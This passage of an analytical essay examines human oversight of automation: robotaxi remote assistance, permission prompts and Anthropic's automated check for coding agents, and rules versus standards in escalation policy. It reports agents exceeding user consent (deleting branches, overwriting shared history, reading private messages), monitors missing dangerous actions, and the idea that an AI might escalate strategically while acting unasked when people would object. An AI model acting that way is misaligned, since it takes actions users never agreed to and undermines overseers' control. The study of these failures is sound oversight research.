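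### What the companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven companies. His staff published the results in March in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Every company refused to disclose how often its cars need help. Aurora said the frequency "varies", and May Mobility said its figures change too fast to be meaningful and could mislead. Without this number, outsiders cannot repeat the queue calculation with real data or tell how close a company is to its limit.

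Waymo was the only company with assistants abroad. They make up half of its remote workforce and need a local driving licence but not an American one. At Motional, all assistants hold American licences except a few who cannot get one because of a disability.

The companies also reported latency, the delay in the connection between car and assistant. The figures below are in milliseconds, one way.

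| Company | Reported delay |
|---|---|
| Aurora | No figure |
| May Mobility | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | 300 from the car to the assistant, 80 back |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Tesla | No figure |
| Waymo | 150 within the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | At worst 333 |

Markey's staff worry that the slower connections could give assistants an outdated picture. At 30 miles an hour, a car moves about two metres in 150 milliseconds and a little over three in 250. The delay could matter for Tesla, whose assistants can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, but it hardly matters when a car has stopped to request help.

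The table leaves out the more important delay, which is the time from a car's request until a human begins to deal with it. Markey had asked for that figure, but most of the companies that gave figures reported how long a signal takes to travel. In the San Francisco blackout, the signal may have taken a fraction of a second, but the cars waited for minutes because no assistant was free.

The Austin incident also gives little support to the worry about assistants overseas. Markey's staff ask whether the assistant had an American licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. But the assistant was in Michigan, and the stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so a picture delayed by a fraction of a second would also have shown them out.

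### Whether a car can reject bad advice

All seven companies replied that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". This reply has some force. If an assistant tells a car to proceed and a pedestrian steps out, the car's own sensors detect the pedestrian and it brakes, so a careless or malicious assistant can't simply drive a robotaxi into a crowd. Waymo likewise stressed in the recall report that its cars could still detect people and avoid collisions while passing the buses.

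But a car asks for help when its own judgement is not good enough, so it can't rely on that judgement to check the answer. The safeguard therefore works best against mistakes that the car would have avoided without asking. In Austin, the car was unsure whether the signals were active and had no better source than the assistant, so it accepted a wrong answer.

Making the car more likely to reject advice would create the opposite problem, because a car that rejects all advice can block a street just as one that receives no answer can. Smith speculates that some cars may have rejected all the advice they received during the blackout, though Waymo's explanation of the backlog makes this less likely to have been the main cause.

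In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) objects to the industry's distinction between advising and driving, and asks whether the robotaxi and its assistant are acceptably safe in combination. That is a better test than whether the assistant can turn the steering wheel. It also makes it harder to treat the person in Novi as a moral crumple zone, because the company chose what to ask them and decided that one reply was enough.

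### Deadlines in the new rules

California adopted new regulations for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out two deadlines that address the kind of trouble the city had in December, when a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and when emergency officials close off an area, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes.

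Neither the department's announcement nor the Assembly committee's overview mentions a deadline for remote assistants to respond to the cars. The rules require the assistants to have training and a driving licence, and the department has confirmed that a foreign licence is acceptable. Companies must also describe how their cars reach a minimal risk condition.

Companies now have to report each "immobilization", including how long it lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle. The term covers only a car that stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it away. A car that blocks a junction for ten minutes while waiting for an answer, then drives on, doesn't seem to count. If so, a repeat of the blackout might produce a few dozen reports for more than 1,500 long stops, and regulators would see little of the harm caused by waiting.

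In March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that the senator had asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and was working on a bill to set standards for delays and for assistants' qualifications and location.

People who share the road with the cars still have few ways to dispute the fallback. When Waymo applied to expand its Californian service, San Diego's public transport agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trams, and cited the blackout. The state's Public Utilities Commission approved the expansion on 14 August 2026. In the decision, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, Huneycutt (2026) explained that such objections were outside the procedure's scope, that road safety was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles, and that the transport agency could raise broader policy in a separate rulemaking.

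## Asking people to approve what AI agents do

AI agents are language models that can run commands and change files by themselves. Unlike robotaxis, which send their questions to assistants whose job is to answer them, agents usually ask the person they are working for, who is often busy with something else. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from coding agents, which write and run software.

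### What a permission prompt leaves to the user

Suppose an engineer at the small social network asks a coding agent to tidy up some old code. The agent reads a few files, then shows the engineer a command and waits for permission to run it. The engineer can allow the command, allow all commands like it from then on, or refuse. This permission request is an escalation, though Chiodo and colleagues would class a bare yes or no as trivial monitoring.

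To answer well, the engineer has to work out what the command will do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the task needs it. The prompt may not help much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 31 of those, the prompt was uninformative. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80, users had switched the prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session.

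Many people who leave permission prompts on don't read them closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners about the prompts. Of 107 respondents, 48 percent said they read them carefully, 34 percent skim them and 21 percent approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

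Reading approval prompts less carefully is partly a sensible use of time. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and it takes 20 seconds to read a prompt properly, a user has to read for about five and a half hours to find one dangerous command. That may be worthwhile if the command would delete a customer database, but not if it would delete a scratch file. A company that sends every command to the user ignores the time this takes, and users compensate by reading less.

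Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be more careful when approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61 percent often approve at least one kind of action without close review. The figure for other developers is 67 percent, which is not significantly different. Yet a mistaken approval can be harder to undo than bad code, because a developer can still fix code before release but may not be able to recover a deleted file.

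Knowing about the risks doesn't help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and click through more prompts. Developers who inspect line-by-line displays of the agent's changes were more careful with several risky kinds of action, perhaps because they are used to having something concrete to check. All of this is self-reported, so the true rates of careless approval may be higher.

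### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with the company's own coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it called a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

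Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked the command. An automated check, in which another language model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers blocked about 17 percent of commands early in a session and about 5 percent of those after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison.

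| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped six (about 5 percent) of the 116 commands that the check missed. Keeping the prompts as a backup to the check would therefore have added very little protection, at least with people who were also approving dozens of routine commands.

The study has two main limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may look harder when their own database is at risk. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it gains when agents run longer without interruption. It says business customers who use the automated check complete about 25 percent more code changes. Even so, real users would have to be more than six times as vigilant as the testers to match the check on commands like these.

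Anthropic also cites users' approval of 97 percent of permission prompts, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9 percent. By contrast, users reject 39 percent of plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before starting. They are evidently willing to say no when they understand the question and care about the answer.

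Anthropic's data from real use show the same pattern as the experiment but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. A language model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

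### What the automated check put into writing

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check, called auto mode, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. A company can ship a permission prompt without deciding what counts as dangerous, because each user decides that for themselves, but an automated check needs instructions, which someone at Anthropic had to write.

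Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that may read files and edit those inside the project without any check, since developers can undo such edits. A model checks most other actions against more than twenty written rules about what to block. The rules cover actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment, such as mass-deleting stored data or switching off security logs. The model's instructions also cover consent. A request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the code) does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them.

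Anthropic designed the check never to approve some actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. When the check blocks something, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual prompts. If no user is present, the agent shuts down instead.

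Anthropic also had to choose how many harmless actions to block to stop a dangerous one. In its check, a fast filter flags suspicious actions and a slower one reasons about them. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents, and misses on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
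| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, adding the second stage prevents nearly 800 false alarms for each additional dangerous action that gets through. A false alarm usually just makes the agent retry, so a cautious user might prefer the fast filter alone. But that filter blocks 8.5 percent of harmless actions, so an agent doing only harmless work would reach 20 blocks after about 235 actions, and the user would be back to clicking through prompts. The rule for returning to the user therefore affects how strict the check can practically be.

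A sample of 52 is small, and Anthropic has since strengthened the check, but users can still see roughly what trade-off they are making. When people approved each command, the rate of missed dangers depended on how tired they were, and no one had published that rate.

A language model has to apply the written rules using an implicit threshold of its own, so the rules do not settle everything. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed change, and the model took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

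### Who wrote the rules and who can change them

Anthropic wrote all the defaults, but users and companies can change some of them.

| Part of the check | Default | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| How to judge an action's real effect and the user's consent | Same for everyone | Anthropic |
| What counts as the user's own environment | Only the current project | Users and their companies |
| What to block, and the exceptions | More than twenty block rules, few exceptions | Users and their companies |
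| What never to approve | Sending data outside | Users and companies can add to the list |

Companies can also require or disable auto mode for their staff. About half of Claude Code's command-line users had created standing permissions for some commands, and many of these permissions were broad enough to allow almost anything. Auto mode ignores the broadest of them while it is on.

Anthropic's account nearly meets the standard for a stated trade-off. It includes the error rates, the reasons and the names of the people who wrote it. Anthropic even concedes that the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who now reviews every action carefully. But the people who can dispute the rules are mainly those who run the agent. If the agent deletes a colleague's work or exposes a customer's address, the colleague and the customer had no say in what counted as dangerous.

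Some automated checks are less open. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June. In the Claude chatbot, they set a tool to "Needs approval", but the system approved the creation of an email draft by itself. They found no way to turn this off except by blocking the tool. The setting created an "appearance" of control, while a model made the decision without notifying the user. Removing the person led Anthropic to publish rules in one product, but apparently not in the chatbot.

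An alternative is to let users write the rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. For a second group, a model approved some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

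The people who wrote rules blocked 40 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 percent for those asked to approve every action and 54 percent for those with the model. The difference from the group with the model was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rule writers could have settled value trade-offs in advance, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw, perhaps because having set a rule made them feel that they had already been careful. Some approvals were also reasonable. All 31 people in this group who were asked whether the assistant could call the airport to confirm a flight said yes, though Yan counts the call as overreach.

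### What to show the reviewer

Designers also have to decide whether to show the reviewer the AI's opinion. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this with online fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements were true, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. They spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was undecided.

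| Who decides | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without the estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with the estimate | 74.9% |

The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and show people the AI's estimate on the rest, though showing it added almost nothing. People did worse than the AI on the confident cases mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much; reduced effort mattered little. The experiments used GPT-4o in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best mix of human and AI decisions would hardly beat letting the AI decide everything. Their measure also counts every mistake equally, which would not suit a company that approves deletions.

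Seeing an AI's answer can make people less accurate on hard cases. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) asked 198 people whether there was an animal in wildlife photos that an AI had been too uncertain to classify. People were right 58.4 percent of the time with no message and 61.9 percent when told only that the AI had deferred. Showing the AI's guess lowered accuracy overall. When people saw a wrong guess and weren't told that the AI had deferred, they were right only 42 percent of the time. Bondi and colleagues suspect that telling people about the deferral made them concentrate, but doubt that the result holds everywhere.

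In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Each case had up to three causes, each needing its own treatment. For some causes, the AI withheld its prediction and displayed the message "the model defers to you". Clinicians then failed to give a needed treatment 42 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent when they had no AI. They gave unneeded treatments about as often as they did without AI. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, or paid more attention to the causes for which the AI did show a prediction.

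In an exploratory comparison, clinicians who had used such tools before showed almost none of this effect, so training may help. But a hospital cannot assume that a doctor who receives an escalated case is as accurate as a doctor working alone. The notice itself can change which mistakes doctors make, and here it led to more untreated patients. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy might miss this, because accuracy was not significantly lower, statistically, than it was without AI.

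Who has the authority to decide matters, as well as what information they have. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) describes a theoretical model by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues in which people work harder to gather information when the decision is theirs. An organisation may therefore do better by leaving a decision to a person, even if the AI would decide better. Improving the AI can make the results worse if it leads people to stop trying.

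This may help explain why users treat prompts and plans differently. An engineer who approves a command can refuse it but seldom has reason to, and gains little by reading it closely, whereas an engineer who reviews a plan can change what the agent builds. The model does not prove this, and the two kinds of review also differ because plans are in ordinary language and come up less often.

### When people interrupt and when agents ask

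Users also supervise agents without waiting for an approval prompt. In February 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of millions of interactions with its models. New users of Claude Code let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 percent. According to Scout OS's *The state of AI agents in 2026*, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of checking every step. But The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints part of the analysis, includes the caveat that manual approval was then the default, so some people may have taken time to find the setting they wanted.

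CFA UK reports that on the hardest tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* lists the reasons for both. In 35 percent of its stops, the agent offered a choice between approaches, which is what Chiodo and colleagues call a real query. In 13 percent, it asked the user to clarify a vague request. People most often interrupted to supply technical context the agent lacked (32 percent).

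Developers want this kind of escalation. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers most often said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent) or changed more than they had asked for (51 percent). Only 34 percent mentioned a risky or destructive command. Most wanted the agent to check in when instructions were ambiguous and before it changed critical code. In a small survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how often a coding agent checks in, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred check-ins at key milestones.

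The user knows better than anyone what the task was supposed to achieve, but often doesn't know what a long command will do. It would be sensible to leave questions about purpose to the user and most questions about technical danger to the automated check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice may be too optimistic, because in Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did.

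### Whether approval makes a bad system look acceptable

Ben Green's 2022 paper on government algorithms makes a more basic criticism of human oversight. Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms, and argues that they have two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The second is that, by assuming people can, the policies make it easier to adopt faulty or controversial systems and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame for harm to the person who was supposed to catch it. Green would require an agency to show in advance that the algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit this case for public approval.

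The argument applies well to permission prompts. A company could sell an agent that can delete a database and point out that it always asks first. After an accident, the log would record that the user clicked "yes", much as Waymo's log records that an assistant answered "No" about the school bus. If people block about one in seven clearly dangerous commands, the prompt does more to protect the company's reputation than the database. The argument also applies to laws that require oversight without testing it.

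The best reply is that Green's evidence counts against particular kinds of oversight, and reviewing plans is a different kind. Users reject two plans in five, so they are not just approving them automatically. Plans could also help the automated check judge consent, which is its main weakness. If a plan lists the branches that the agent will delete, the user's approval is much better evidence of what they agreed to than a vague request to clean up.

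However, a rejected plan shows that the user wanted something else, not that they noticed a danger. An agent can also choose a harmful command while carrying out a good plan. Green's standard would require a test like the one Anthropic ran on its prompts, with a dangerous step hidden in an otherwise reasonable plan. Anthropic's announcement reports no such test. If users caught most of those steps, Anthropic could defend plan review as a safeguard. If they caught one in seven, plan review would still help users get the software they want, but Anthropic could not cite it as a reason to trust the agent with a live database.

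## Deciding which trade-offs to settle in advance

No escalation policy can answer every question in advance. Anthropic's written rules, for example, still leave its automated check to judge whether a user has agreed to an action. Whoever writes a policy has to choose which value questions to settle for every case and which to leave to the reviewer when a case arises. A policy that says "reviewers will use their judgement" may leave a question open because that is the better choice, or because the writer wants to avoid giving an unpopular answer.

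### How often the question comes up

Legal scholars distinguish rules, whose content is fixed in advance, from standards, whose content is decided when someone judges a case. "Do not drive faster than 90 km/h" is a rule, while "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. The threshold in an escalation policy is a rule about which cases go to a person, who then often applies a standard.

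Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that a rule takes more effort to write, because somebody has to work out the answer before any case arises. A standard takes more effort to use, because whoever judges a case has to work out the answer then, and people who want to know beforehand what is allowed have to guess. The more often a question recurs, the stronger the case for a rule. Kaplow separates this choice from how detailed a law should be, so a rule can be long and intricate.

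Suppose that writing a rule for screenshots of threats, like the woman's, would take the network 190 hours more than writing a vague standard, and that a reviewer needs one minute per screenshot with the rule and 30 minutes without it. The rule saves 29 minutes per screenshot, so the network recovers the extra writing time after about 393 cases. That takes 11 weeks if five screenshots arrive a day and 79 years if five arrive a year.

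This calculation counts only labour, but a rule will misjudge some posts that a careful reviewer would get right. Suppose it causes eight extra mistakes per 100 cases, and the network considers each mistake as bad as five hours of work. The mistakes are then equivalent to 24 minutes of work per case, which reduces the saving to five minutes, and the rule needs 2,280 cases to make up for the initial work. If a mistake is as bad as ten hours of work, the rule never makes up for it. The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends on both the number of cases and how bad a mistake is, and the latter is the same value judgement that sets the threshold.

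Companies are likely to leave too many trade-offs unsettled if they consider only the burdens on themselves. A woman who wonders whether she may publish a threat has to guess what a reviewer will think, and that burden falls on her rather than the network. But people who write threats also read the rules. If the network announces that a weekday plus a bad outcome counts as a threat, they will leave out the weekday. This is a good reason to keep the details of detection private, but not to conceal how many jokes the network would delete to stop one threat, because knowing that number hardly helps anyone evade the program.

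### Agreeing on a case without agreeing on principles

Even a rule that takes little effort may be a bad idea if writing it forces people to resolve a disagreement that doesn't affect the case. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, notes that people in legal disputes often agree on a result and a narrow reason for it without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Sunstein considers this an important source of social stability and a way for people with different beliefs to respect each other.

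Three moderators might all want to leave the woman's screenshot up with the man's face blurred. One believes victims have a right to speak, another expects her warning to prevent violence, and the third thinks a man who threatens someone can't complain when she quotes him. All three can accept the explanation that she posted it to warn others and that blurring protects him from a mob. If the company made them first agree on how free expression ranks against safety, they might argue for months.

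The argument works only where people agree about the case. Muslim raters and other raters disagreed about whether "See you on Friday" under a photo of a mosque was a threat, so focusing on the specific case would not bring them to agreement. If the policy left that question open, the answer would depend on which reviewer received the post. A company can check whether its reviewers agree by giving the same 50 posts to several of them separately. If they nearly always reach the same result, the company can put off settling the principle, but if they split, they are already applying different policies.

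Moderators also differ from judges on a panel, who hear the same case and have to talk to each other. Moderators usually decide alone, so they may appear to agree only because nobody has compared their decisions. The people Sunstein describes also give reasons, though modest ones. His argument supports leaving the philosophy out of an explanation, but it doesn't excuse a company from giving one.

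### Gaps that nobody could have filled

Some questions stay open because the author never thought of them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the goals that designers give an AI system to a contract, which never specifies what to do in every possible situation. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People can't foresee every situation or describe all of them clearly, and trying often isn't worth the effort. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that mistakes in specifying an AI's goals are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models and adds that human values are hard to translate into a training signal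 even when designers have foreseen the situation.

Somebody therefore needs the right to decide what the contract doesn't cover. In the economic theory that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on, this right should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract most affect the joint result. If the quality of a moderation decision depends mainly on how thoroughly the reviewer examines the context, and no instruction can guarantee thoroughness, that is a reason to give the reviewer the final word.

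The right to decide may not give someone much control by itself. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to decide in practice. Someone who clicks through dozens of permission prompts has formal authority over an AI agent but hardly any real authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects a well-informed superior to intervene also has less reason to gather information. If a network lets supervisors overturn any decision they dislike, its moderators may stop investigating.

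People use shared norms to fill gaps in their instructions. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract doesn't mention, because she knows that her employer, the courts and her own conscience would blame her for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. This is an advantage of sending unforeseen cases to a person, but only if that person knows the relevant norms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make the case harder by supposing that the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, or that the vase is sacred to the patients who need it. A contract moderator on another continent, who knows neither the users nor their slang, may have little more relevant information than the robot.

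They also note that a party may deliberately leave something out of a contract because mentioning it would reveal information the party prefers to keep private. The social network has such a reason to keep quiet about its fallback, since a written rule for unread posts would invite users to ask how many posts go unread.

### What silence protects

*Tragic Choices* (1978), by the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt, is about how societies distribute things that people may die without. According to Kirkus Reviews, most of the book's examples come from medical technology, and advanced societies can expect more such decisions because new technology creates new kinds of scarcity. Calabresi and Bobbitt separate the decision about how much of a scarce good to provide from the decision about who gets it. Societies often hand the second decision to a jury-like body that represents the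 public and doesn't explain its verdicts. Nobody then has to declare that one patient's life is worth less than another's, and the society can keep affirming that every life is priceless.

Leaving some trade-offs unstated has some merit. A published ranking of patients could insult the people at the bottom and weaken a belief in equality that does good elsewhere. Some necessary decisions might also never happen if a politician had to defend them. Brookings (2013) describes how politicians can escape deadlock by passing decisions to unelected bodies or by setting up automatic triggers for unpopular changes.

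Like a jury, a moderator gives no reasons for a decision. But a jury's twelve members hear both sides and deliberate together, while a moderator works alone and spends 40 seconds on each post. Escalating posts to moderators also draws attention away from the network's decision about how much human review to provide. Two more moderators a day could read the thousand posts that the network leaves unread, but a user who complains will hear only that a reviewer made a difficult judgement.

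*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) provides evidence on why an organisation might prefer it that way. The researchers asked 228 people to judge a hospital director who could save a five-year-old boy with a liver transplant. In one version, the operation would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and salaries. The researchers call this a taboo trade-off because it weighs something people hold sacred against money. In the other version, which they call a tragic trade-off, the only available liver could save either this boy or another one. Some participants read that the director found the decision easy and made it quickly, while others read that it was very difficult and took much thought. The table shows their average outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

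| What the director weighed | Quick, easy decision | Long, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| A child's life against $1 million | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One child's life against another's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants thought better of a director who deliberated at length when the choice was between lives, but worse when it was between a life and money. When money was involved, even a director who saved the boy drew more outrage after long deliberation (3.43) than after deciding at once (1.51). Participants were most willing to punish a director who thought for a long time and then chose the hospital's other needs.

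An organisation that keeps careful records of how it weighed safety against wages is therefore creating evidence that can be used against it. It can instead describe the trade-off differently. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. Escalation makes this easier. A company that saves two salaries by leaving a thousand posts unread is making a taboo trade-off between safety and money. A moderator who struggles over a screenshot faces a tragic one, between one user's safety and another's freedom to speak. The company can make its own trade-off look tragic by talking only about the moderator's.

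The experiment's participants judged only an imaginary person, and the researchers varied the length and difficulty of the decision together, so we can't tell which mattered. Taboos also vary with the audience. In another experiment in the same paper, libertarian students hardly minded the idea of selling organs or votes, unlike liberals, conservatives and socialists. Outrage may not be the only reason for silence. *Coping With Trade-Offs*, by Tetlock, Lupia and colleagues, says that psychological research could give readers the impression that trade-offs are too complex, stressful and socially awkward for people to manage well.

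Others deny that there is a trade-off. Silicon Continent's *Politics without trade-offs* describes an analysis of tens of thousands of European Parliament speeches from 2019 to 2024, which found that when a policy becomes expensive, politicians argue about its cost and also change how they describe reality.

The best argument in this research for staying silent about a trade-off is that some commitments partly consist in refusing to name a price. A parent who works out what a child is worth in dollars has already damaged the relationship, whatever the answer. Tetlock and colleagues summarise the idea as "To compare is to destroy." But the network already compared safety with money when it set its budget, and its silence shields the company from outrage but doesn't protect users from threats. It could disclose the choice without putting a price on anyone by publishing how many reported posts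 go unread and how many more moderators it would need to read them.

### Choices that come before the first case

An author may leave a question to the reviewer and find that engineers have already answered it. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, trace value choices through three stages of building an AI system:

- In design, engineers choose what the system can represent. If the network's program produces only a threat score, no later policy can use it to escalate posts that name a child.
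- In training, they choose the data and decide which mistakes to test for, and so whose readings of a post the program learns.
- In deployment, the organisation decides whether people can leave the system or object to what it does.

Dobbe and colleagues' main example is Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare photos of members of Congress with publicly available arrest photos. It wrongly matched some members, 40 percent of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a sensitive task. The product has a slider for this threshold, with advice on how to set it for different uses. Some of the recommended values seem arbitrary to Dobbe and colleagues.

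Amazon let the customer decide the trade-off between missed matches and false ones. A police force that buys the service has the authority to change the setting, but a person it wrongly matches is not a customer, can't stop using the product, and may never learn what the setting was. Amazon's defence and the ACLU's complaint can both be correct, because the ACLU used the product against advice and the product allowed any customer to do the same.

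Dobbe and colleagues use Chang's idea of parity to argue that no numerical threshold can settle such choices, and that the people affected need ways to dissent before, during and after development. They criticise Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield for assuming that a correct ranking of values exists and that machines could learn it from society's norms. This is only partly fair, because Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think building one community's values into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. The two groups still disagree about where to look when a specification doesn't cover a case. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield look to the courts and culture that already fill gaps in contracts, while Dobbe and colleagues look to the people affected. The people affected seem the better source for the post under the photo of the mosque, since the raters' disagreement suggests that there is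 no shared norm to consult.

Dobbe and colleagues also want "don't build it" to remain an option if the dissent continues. An escalation policy can't offer this option, because it assumes the system will run and specifies only who handles the exceptions.

### When a policy really assigns the question

These arguments suggest that an author who leaves a question open for a reviewer owes them the authority to choose any reasonable option, and enough time and information to use it. Without these, the outcome will depend on the designer or the deadline instead. The reviewer must also give reasons, because otherwise nobody can dispute the decision. Past decisions have to guide later ones, or each reviewer will end up applying a different policy.

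The table applies these conditions to two invented cases. In one, people post screenshots of threats they have received, and the network sends the screenshots to a panel of two senior moderators. In the other, a bank's program approves the clear loan applications and passes the doubtful ones to branch managers.

| Condition | The network's panel | The bank's managers |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can leave the post up, blur it, remove it or ask for changes | Can approve, refuse or change the terms |
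| Time | Half an hour, with the man's face blurred in the meantime | An hour |
| Information | The whole conversation and the woman's explanation | The full file and a call with the applicant |
| Reasons | Two sentences, which the woman can read and the man can request | "Approved" or "declined" |
| Past decisions | The panel can search them and must explain any departure | Managers never see each other's decisions |

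The panel passes because, even if it decides badly, the woman can see why it removed her post and point to an earlier one that it left up. The panel's decisions will also gradually answer the question that the policy left open. Kaplow notes that a standard turns into a rule when later judges follow earlier rulings. After the panel has decided a few hundred screenshots, the network could write down the rule it has been following.

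The bank fails, although its managers have far more time and discretion than any content moderator. Suppose two bakers with nearly identical accounts apply at different branches and only one gets a loan. The other asks why and is told it was the manager's judgement. Now suppose a manager's bonus rises by $100 for every loan repaid and falls by $5,000 for every default. A manager who thinks only of the bonus will refuse anyone whose chance of repaying is below about 98 percent. The bank never announced this threshold and may not know it has one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economists' warning that rewarding work that is easy to measure can distort work that is hard to measure, as when a teacher whose pay depends on test scores teaches to the test. Here, the bonus penalises managers for defaults, which are easy to count, but not for refusing good businesses, which are hard to count.

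A large number of escalations doesn't show that a policy meets these conditions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that how often a powerful AI asks for human input is, alone, a poor sign that it shares our goals. The system could ask often when the answer has little effect on its own goals, and act without asking when it expects people to object. Companies can do something similar by escalating thousands of routine posts while applying a default to the ones that would be embarrassing to discuss.

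### Thousands of similar cases a day

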